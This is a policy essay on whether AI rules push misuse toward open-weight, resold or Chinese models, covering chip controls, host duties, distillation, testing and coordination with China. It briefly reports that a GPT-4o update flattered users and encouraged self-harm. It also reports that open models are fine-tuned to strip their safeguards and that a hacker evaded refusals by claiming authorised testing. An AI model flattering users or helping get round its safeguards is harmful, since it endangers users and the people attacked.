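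Market-share figures don't measure how much harm moves to another supplier. Suppose 1,000 people use a model and five of them misuse it. If a shutdown drives out all 1,000 and 300 switch to a Chinese model, market share will shift a lot, but the amount of harm that moves depends on what the five do. The harmless switchers matter only indirectly, by bringing the Chinese supplier revenue and feedback. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article about Moonshot's model, Chinese developers first published their weights largely to gain users, attention and feedback.

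### How good is the substitute?

When a donor switches from a candidate to a super PAC, the amount given stays the same, although it buys less advertising. Someone who misuses AI and switches to a downloadable model gets one that is several months behind the best closed models. That lag matters for difficult attacks but hardly at all for scam emails.

But downloadable AI models keep improving, whereas a super PAC's dollar will buy about as much next year as it does now. Next year's downloadable models will probably do things that only the best closed models can do today. The 527 groups could take large gifts as soon as the soft money ban began, so money moved within one election cycle. Someone whom a closed model refuses today may have to wait for an equally capable open one. Displacement of the most difficult misuse should therefore start low and rise, and a study of the first few months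 after a rule took effect would understate the eventual amount.

Models outside the rules also get some of their ability through distillation, which means training on the outputs of regulated developers' models. Regulated developers can therefore weaken these models by guarding their outputs, though people disagree about how much this would achieve. Interconnects argues that Kimi K3 is too good for unauthorised distillation to have contributed more than a little. Campaign finance has no close counterpart, because a party can't reduce what an outside group's money buys by guarding its own accounts.

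### Can the law close the way out?

The US Constitution protects independent expenditures, so Congress can't ban them. The courts have also made them easier to fund. In *Why Limits on Contributions to Super PACs Should Survive Citizens United*, Alschuler, Tribe and colleagues object that the *SpeechNow* ruling kept the limits on contributions to candidates but removed the limits on contributions to "less responsible groups".

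The legal protection for published weights looks weaker, though a ban would still face obstacles. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that US export regulations generally exempt freely published software. Putting a Chinese company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, restricts what Americans may export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. The main emergency-powers statute exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could amend these laws, but it could not overturn *Buckley* with a statute. If courts treated the publication of weights as protected speech, the two cases would be much more alike.

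AI rules face greater practical obstacles than campaign finance rules because a published model, unlike money spent on an election, can be used again for as long as somebody keeps a copy. A ban adopted now would leave existing models in circulation and could only slow their improvement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

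The way around AI rules is also largely foreign, so another government could narrow it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Interconnects, however, interpreted Xi Jinping's speech that month as a firm commitment to openness. Unlike super PACs, which have a constitutional right to operate, the supply of new Chinese weights depends on decisions that Beijing could change.

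### Are the outside suppliers less accountable?

The hydraulic argument fits AI best on the question of accountability. Campaign limits applied to candidates and parties, the most visible actors in an election, and AI laws apply to a few large developers. Some political nonprofits conceal their donors, much as resellers of AI access conceal their users.

However, candidates and parties answer to voters, while AI developers answer to regulators, courts and customers. Developers can also monitor their users and cut them off.

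Super PACs still have to publish reports, but someone who runs downloaded model weights on a private machine leaves no public record. Displacement can therefore reduce accountability more in AI than in campaign finance. The loss is smaller when a reseller passes requests to the original developer, whose filters still apply, or when an American cloud company hosts an open-weight model and regulators can reach the host.

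### The case that limits hand the field to China

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American technology companies responded with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The companies accept that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

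Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* explains how China could come to lead in open models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a leading model, and many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one. They will build on open models, so limits on American releases would steer them to Chinese ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that American researchers could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and spread them through new releases. If the United States stopped releasing open models, malicious users might instead download more dangerous Chinese ones.

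Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones. But the United States had not banned its developers from publishing weights, so such a ban can't have caused China's lead. Downloads also measure who supplies AI rather than who misuses it. A university that builds on Alibaba's Qwen may reduce American influence without doing any of the harm counted in the break-even test.

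Interconnects addresses misuse more directly. It cites an Axios report that the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Interconnects warns that this would leave Americans with models that restrict security work, while attackers elsewhere could use strong Chinese models to probe American systems. Weaker defences would make attacks more harmful, including those by people who had never used a regulated model.

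Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes an economic case against banning Chinese models, arguing that a ban would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States and raise prices there.

A more careful version of the argument distinguishes denying access from regulating developers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that foreign customers learned from the order against Anthropic's models not to rely on American AI, but that domestic safety rules need not give China the lead. China requires a security assessment before a public AI service launches, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that review before release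 can coexist with rapid progress, but weaker evidence about the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities, because the Chinese rules focus on content.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. They date the release to the day after the order, a few days earlier than OpenRouter's usage figures suggest. On either date, Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order could have influenced how Z.ai marketed the model but not whether Z.ai built it.

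### The case for extending duties to open models

MacCarthy would require open-weight models to pass the same safety review as closed ones and would ban those that fail. MacCarthy answers the objection that only outlaws would then have the banned models by noting that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud computers, and US law can reach both. A ban would push dangerous models into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies don't use.

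That should stop many casual users. It would do less against a skilled attacker, who needs only one copy and can easily share it. MacCarthy acknowledges that US law can't easily reach offshore companies and computers, and proposes cooperating with China to close that gap. In MacCarthy's view, making access to the American market conditional on safety compliance would give Washington something to bargain with.

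In a July statement published by Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, because the people likely to launch attacks are rarely legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and says the tests would have to be global to work. He also disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, because a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

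Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiers of openness based on tested risk. Much of this side therefore agrees with the letter's signatories that the government shouldn't ban open weights as a category. Deciding what happens when a model fails its tests is harder. A rule that only requires the developer to report the result works like disclosure, but one that lets the government block the release restricts access and gives users who wanted the model a reason to look abroad.

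Stout opposes restrictions on open models but gives a reason to keep duties on the closed developers that critics call easy targets. These developers can see account creation, payments and request patterns, so they may be able to prevent some misuse more easily than anyone else. On this argument, regulating a visible company can make sense even when others remain outside the rules.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting. It estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months, which gives society some warning, and predicts that governments will act after a first serious incident. It also says campaigners probably couldn't win a ban before then. The argument is more persuasive for hacking, where attacks are frequent and most early losses would be financial, than for biology. The article concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress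 so fast, that a small warning incident might never come.

### Who benefits from each argument?

More than 230 organisations are behind the industry letter, according to Lawfare. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Amazon and Microsoft rent them computers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Meta and Mistral publish weights. Signatories such as DoorDash and Uber buy AI and benefit from cheaper models.

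OpenAI signed the letter although it sells closed models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company also asked for mandatory testing and incident reporting. Anthropic, the most prominent company that didn't sign, would gain if competitors that give their models away faced higher costs. Amodei denies that this motivates Anthropic's policy.

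The Chinese government has an interest too, since foreign use of Chinese models increases its influence. In *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, published in the state-run Global Times, Su (2026) praised the American companies' stance. Similarly, in campaign finance, Johnson and Pardue, who argue that donors' money moved to outside groups, have ties to a party committee that wanted looser limits. These interests make independent measurements more valuable than either side's predictions, though they don't refute anyone's argument.

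### What each kind of rule is likely to do

The campaign finance record is a better guide to rules that stop people from getting something they want than to rules that require developers to test models or publish information.

| Kind of rule | AI example | Who loses access | Closest campaign finance rule | Expected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone | Soft money ban | Low in a short shutdown, higher in a lasting one |
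| Access restriction | A regional ban or a release limited to vetted partners | Everyone outside the permitted group | Contribution limit | High among people with the money or skill to find another route |
| Safeguard mandate | The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks | People whose requests the model refuses | None close | High among determined misusers, low among casual ones |
| Reporting duty | California's SB 53 | Nobody directly | Donor disclosure | Near zero among users |

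These are predictions from the four conditions and the limited evidence so far, not measured rates.

A shutdown affects harmless and harmful users alike, so it should move the most activity, though much of it may stay with regulated developers. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could still use its other models and OpenAI's. A permanent shutdown of every leading American model would leave only outside suppliers, which would make the hydraulic argument much stronger.

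Access restrictions give resellers a steady market of excluded customers. Gomes expects less displacement if governments also offer monitored and subsidised access, though people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. Offering such access resembles the campaign finance proposals to keep a lawful route attractive.

The campaign finance comparison is most misleading for safeguard mandates. A contribution limit applies to honest and corrupt donors alike because nobody can reliably tell them apart. A model can refuse a request for attack code and still help with ordinary programming, so a well-targeted safeguard gives few harmless users a reason to switch to an unregulated model. But the people it turns away may be unusually persistent, so counting the users who switch could understate how much harm moves with them.

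Most duties in the three state laws resemble donor disclosure more than contribution limits. Disclosure gives secretive donors a reason to move their money, and a reporting duty could likewise lead a secretive developer to stay below a threshold. But a reporting duty gives a scammer no reason to switch models unless the developer also tightens its safeguards.

Federal law could soon move beyond reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. If Congress passed it, the experience with contribution limits would become more relevant, because developers could no longer meet their duties just by testing and reporting.

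Use of open-weight models will probably keep growing under any of these rules because the models are cheap and improving. As with outside political spending, growth after a new law would be weak evidence that the law had displaced anyone.

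## Which AI policies would limit displacement?

Rules on regulated developers work better if fewer misusers move elsewhere (a lower displacement rate, d, in the break-even test) or if those who move do less harm (a lower relative harm, h). A policy that weakens outside models or protects potential victims also limits harm by people who never used a regulated model. Nearly every policy leaves misusers some other route, so its effect depends largely on how much worse that route is for them.

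### Chip controls

A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. The controls affect misuse indirectly, by slowing the Chinese developers whose weights a misuser might download. This lengthens the capability lag and lowers h for difficult misuse.

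For years Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting the chips abroad. The US government alleges that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and also rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Moonshot was reportedly looking for more chips in Europe in early November (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

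A Commerce Department rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips would reach it. A single attacker can run a downloaded model on far fewer chips,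 although training a leading model takes far more.

The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, as Canada's election spending caps do with connected actors. An owner who later switches existing chips to Chinese customers also needs a licence. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

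Moonshot reacted within days by abandoning a plan to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company say it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

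Less frequent releases would increase Moonshot's average lag behind the best closed model. If each new Moonshot model is five months behind at release and falls further behind until the next one, releasing every 12 months instead of every six would raise the average lag from eight months to 11. The maximum lag would rise from 11 months to 17. The lag of the best downloadable model would grow by less if another developer published a strong one in between. The estimate also relies on insiders' expectations about a rule that is less than three weeks old, and Moonshot may keep some of its access.

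### How badly do the chip controls leak?

Smuggling is the main way around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000.

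Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons.

Nvidia denied for years that smugglers were getting its best chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reversed that position before a Senate committee on 3 December, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating one customer, Megaspeed, and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang describes new technology for detecting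 smuggled chips but concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

The displacement rate is the number of chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, divided by the number of additional chips China would have bought legally without the controls. Nobody knows the second number. If it is two million H100-equivalents, the displacement rate is 33%. The rate reaches 100% only if Chinese companies wanted no more than the 660,000 they smuggled. That seems unlikely, since the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the United States will produce about 6.9 million of the far more powerful B300 chips, or their equivalent, in 2026 alone. But China also restricts imports of Nvidia's chips, so American policy did not cause the whole shortfall.

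Chinese chips offer less scope for getting around the controls for now. By the same estimate, Huawei makes only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. But the controls give Chinese buyers a reason to fund domestic chipmakers, so that scope could grow.

Chinese companies can also rent under someone else's name. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on Alibaba's behalf. Chinese companies could instead rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected operators, though training one large model across separate sites is slow.

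Data centre operators in Asia are losing some Chinese customers because of the controls and are approaching American clients to replace them. The Business Times reports that the price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7% in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. The controls may not have caused that fall, but cheaper rentals help everyone the controls do not cover, including people who want to run open-weight models.

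### Customer checks by cloud companies and hosts

Banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments. Governments could require similar "know your customer" checks from companies that sell access to AI models or the hardware to run them. The November chip rule already comes close for large Chinese customers, because a data centre must find out where a customer's parent company is based.

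How much misuse an intermediary can prevent depends on what it sells. A company that hosts an open-weight model and answers requests through an API can read those requests, filter them and close accounts. A cloud company that only rents out servers can see who pays and how much computing power they use, but usually not what they ask the model. Nobody has either kind of oversight over a model on a private machine.

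*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI examples. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

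Duties on intermediaries therefore cover commercial use far better than private copies. A business wants a reliable service, pays by invoice and has a reputation to protect, so it will usually choose a host that follows the law. The most capable open models need expensive hardware, which pushes individuals towards hosts and cloud companies too. But these duties don't affect someone running a small model on a laptop.

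The White House considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches involving those models. A host can't predict or prevent every breach, so it might stop offering the models to anyone. If hosts instead had to check customers, filter the most dangerous requests and report serious incidents, ordinary users would still have a monitored service and less reason to download the weights.

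Where the check happens also matters. A commentary in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check everyone who downloads one, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about misuse inside the United States. This is a strong objection to checks on downloads, since one person who passes can copy the file for everyone else, but a much weaker one to checks on hosting, where each user keeps returning to the same company.

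Identity checks would hurt resellers and distillers more than a lone misuser. Suppose it costs $50 to get a false identity past a check. A network of almost 25,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic linked to Alibaba, would have to spend about $1.25 million, and more to replace accounts the developer closed, while a misuser who needs one account would spend $50. The main risk for that misuser is that the police trace them through the payment or the false documents, which may deter a casual offender but not someone in a country that won't cooperate with the police.

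Honest customers lose privacy, and compliance burdens small hosts that have few staff to handle it. Some users would leave for foreign hosts that ask no questions. Others would run the weights themselves, without the little monitoring a host provides.

Regulation could also target websites that distribute model weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Regulators could require websites to remove such models when someone reports them. This would make the models harder to find but would not delete existing copies.

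### Guarding outputs against distillation

Regulated developers can also weaken outside models by protecting their own models' answers from distillation. Anthropic's estimate of its own success covers only how much data distillers collect, not how good their models become.

There is now some evidence of an effect on Chinese models. The Business Times reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed that date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. One would expect such a delay if Z.ai depended on the outputs of American models. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and a model with about three trillion parameters could be late for many reasons. Z.ai also released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 on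 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

Distillation and chips are partial substitutes. A former Alibaba engineer explains in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because the answer to one expensive query can be reused. Tighter chip controls therefore increase demand for distillation, and better protection of model outputs increases demand for chips. Combining the two policies leaves Chinese developers less able to replace one with the other.

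Labs can also get around these safeguards by buying training data openly from data brokers, which a ban on fraudulent accounts doesn't prevent. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese labs, and argues that the government could use existing law to stop the sales. Distillers can also keep using answers they have already collected, so any slowdown should be gradual.

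Honest users pay part of the price, because they can no longer read the model's full reasoning to check its work.

### The same tests for open and closed models

If testing duties depended on capability, a developer would have to test any sufficiently capable model for dangerous skills before release, whether it planned to sell access or publish the weights. Developers could then no longer avoid the rule by publishing the weights. The duty could also lower h if the tests kept the most dangerous weights from being published or led developers to weaken particular skills.

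The EU comes closest to this design, since its systemic-risk tier does not exempt open models. The American federal review apparently excludes open models. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy argues for including them because even their ordinary use creates foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce to an acceptable level. Just Security also recommends judging open models individually.

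Even when developers of open and closed models have the same duties, their models need different tests. A closed model should be tested with the filters its users will face. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so its test should measure what the model does after someone has tried to remove them, which Casper and colleagues call a tampering evaluation. They also suggest staged deployment, in which a developer offers limited access first and watches for unexpected uses. This matters more for an open model because its full release can't be undone.

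Testing requirements for open-weight models are hard to enforce. Once the weights are public, a government institute can test them without the developer's help, but by then it's too late to stop the release. Testing them before release requires the developer's cooperation, and a Chinese developer may see no reason to give it.

Governments could offer access to their markets in return for testing. The United States, for example, might allow American cloud companies to host only models whose developers had submitted them for testing. This would give developers some reason to comply, because most businesses use open models through hosts. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that companies from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks can offer any public model, and that their competition pushes its price towards the cost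 of computing. A developer shut out of those services would lose users and influence in the United States, but little direct revenue, since it gives the weights away.

US law provides few existing ways to block the release of AI model weights. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule formally removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created for certain model weights in January 2025. Any licensing system could also face a free speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into a licensing system either way.

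Testing would cost small open developers proportionately more than large closed ones, unless the government paid for it. A developer that failed the tests could still publish its model abroad, where a determined attacker could download it.

### Vetted access for defenders

Restrictions on a powerful model also shut out people who would use it to protect others. Developers can reduce this problem by giving approved organisations access that the public lacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. It later gave trusted partners access to Mythos 5 on similar terms.

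These programmes lower h by giving defenders a head start. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about five months to match Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so the partners had about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model of similar strength. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time and how widely the fixes spread.

Vetting could also make ordinary refusals more effective. The hacker whose files OALABS obtained kept using Claude and GPT-5.2 by claiming that the attacks were authorised security tests, which a model can't check. If real testers could prove who they were, a developer could refuse everyone else's requests for attack code with less fear of driving legitimate customers to open-weight models. Safeguards would then stop more misuse without displacing much more legitimate work.

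But any list of approved organisations leaves out some defenders. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access to Mythos, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software may never hear about the programme. Defenders who don't qualify may turn to resellers or open models. Attackers have a strong reason to steal an approved organisation's login, which would give them a better model with fewer safeguards than they could get elsewhere.

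### A safe harbour for American open weights

As a different lawful route, the Manhattan Institute proposes granting an antitrust safe harbour to AI companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. American AI companies have asked Congress for such a safe harbour, which would protect them from competition lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation.

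According to the proposal, businesses choose Chinese open models partly because American releases are voluntary, one-off events that nobody can plan around. It also cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones. The proposal thus resembles the campaign finance idea of redirecting money instead of trying to block it.

The benefit for legitimate users is plausible. It would also address the objection in Just Security's earlier commentary that limits on American releases would steer the world towards Chinese models. The effect on misuse is much less certain, because a misuser can strip the safeguards from an American open model too. Persuading people to download American weights therefore does not by itself lower d or h.

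The effect of a release depends on how capable the model is. Misusers gain little if an American company publishes a model no stronger than the best Chinese one already available, but a stronger model shrinks the lag for everyone and raises h. The schedule would push companies toward releasing stronger models, since a model that trails the Chinese ones won't win many users. An independent evaluator would need the power to delay a release even when the company was about to miss its deadline.

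The antitrust half seems more useful against displacement. If companies could share information about fraudulent accounts, a distiller banned by one company would find it harder to move to another. But the two halves partly conflict, because developers could distil the new American open models on their own machines, without an account that anyone could ban. The companies releasing those models would therefore have to accept that rivals would gain whatever capabilities distillation could transfer.

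### Patching, DNA screening and tamper resistance

Defences for potential victims work against misuse from any source. If a company has repaired a flaw in its software, it doesn't matter whether the attacker has a closed model, a resold account or downloaded weights.

A longer lag and better defences reinforce each other, as patching shows. Suppose a new closed model reveals a set of flaws, and defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months. If a downloadable model can exploit the same flaws five months later, about 18% of the machines are still exposed. If the lag is eight months, about 6% are. The extra three months cut the exposure by almost two-thirds. If nobody patched, they would only postpone the attacks.

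Patching is less effective in practice because some machines have no one to maintain them, a hurried repair can break a working system, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Attackers can also switch to methods that do not need a software flaw, such as tricking employees into revealing their passwords.

In biology, an equivalent defence applies when someone moves from the computer to the laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who is buying. Many already do so voluntarily. This screening is valuable because knowledge is becoming harder to restrict. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models frequently exceeded human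 experts in biology. That was more than a year ago, and open-weight models, which can be downloaded, have usually been less than a year behind on general tests, so some have probably reached a similar level. Published measurements of dangerous biological skills are too sparse to confirm this.

Voluntary screening of DNA orders can displace risk, because a buyer whom one company refuses can order from another that doesn't screen. Desktop machines that make DNA could become another way to avoid screening. A law requiring all sellers to screen, including makers of those machines, would make both routes harder to use, but would cause researchers some delay and expense. Screening can't stop someone who obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that badly designed protections can backfire, and argue that US export rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may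 be increasing the risk.

Developers can also try to make open weights less dangerous before they publish them. They can leave harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or use tamper-resistant training, which aims to make harmful abilities hard to restore through fine-tuning. These protections are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too, which isn't true of a separate filter.

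Casper and colleagues find mixed results for filtering training data. Several studies greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. In one, the filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Removing a whole scientific field seems more durable than removing a narrow topic or teaching the model to refuse. Hacking is harder to filter out because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro was still strong at hacking after Moonshot had cut hacking data.

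Casper and colleagues write that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Safeguards that are harder to remove would still stop many casual misusers, who today can often download a version that someone else has already modified. But one skilled person can remove them and share the result. Misusers can also pick another model that never had such safeguards, so these safeguards do little unless the developers of all the strongest open models, including Chinese developers, adopt them.

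### Coordination with China

A common standard in the United States and China would reduce the largest outside supply of capable models. In one model of carbon markets, China's participation similarly led to a sharp reduction in leakage. A few Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so an agreement would need few participants to have a large effect.

So far the two governments have mostly argued about distillation, and their talks in July produced no firm commitments. Beijing has reason to protect the practice because it makes AI cheaper to use in factories. AsiaOne reports that eight Chinese agencies published a manufacturing policy in January that supports distillation.

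US-China relations have worsened since the summer. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes how the accusations over Kimi K3 raised tensions in late July. Lawfare reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions a live option. The US government announced the remote-access rule days before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

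Chip controls slow Chinese developers without Beijing's consent, but they also make Beijing less willing to cooperate with Washington. The United States could offer to relax some of the controls in return for safety tests that it could verify. That would be a bad deal if China agreed to the tests but did not carry them out.

A narrow agreement looks more realistic than a general one. Both governments would suffer from a model that helped criminals attack hospitals or banks, or helped terrorists make a pathogen. They could agree on tests for those abilities, and on withholding the weights of models that failed, without settling who owns an American model's outputs. Even then, weights that are already public would stay in use, and developers in other countries could release some models like those withheld.

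### How each policy affects the three routes

People who misuse AI get capability from outside the regulated developers as open weights, through resellers, or directly from foreign services. Nobody has measured how any of these policies changes the displacement of misuse, so the entries below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Policy | Open weights | Resale | Foreign provision | Main way around it |
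|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and remote-access controls | Slow new models, leave existing ones | Little effect | Slow and limit Chinese services | Smuggling, hidden or small rentals |
| Customer checks and duties on hosts | Cover hosted and rented use, not private copies | Strong against networks of accounts, weak against one person | Weak without foreign cooperation | Private machines, foreign hosts |
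| Anti-distillation measures | May weaken future models | Make large networks costlier to run | May weaken future services | Stored answers, bought data |
| Same tests for open and closed models | Strong for developers that need the market | Little effect | Depend on market access | Publishing abroad |
| Vetted access for defenders | Reduces harm if defenders use the head start | Reduces legitimate demand, but approved accounts become targets | Reduces harm if defenders use the head start | Stolen logins |
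| Safe harbour for American weights | Attracts legitimate users, could strengthen misusers | Shared warnings help developers ban resellers | Draws customers from Chinese services | Distilling the released models |
| Patching and DNA screening | Work | Work | Work | Unpatched machines, sellers that don't screen |
| Data filtering and tamper resistance | Slow casual misusers | No effect | Work only if foreign developers adopt them | Fine-tuning, unprotected models |
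| Agreement with China | Could limit the most dangerous new weights | Could close Chinese resellers | Strongest of these policies, if verified | Existing weights, other countries |
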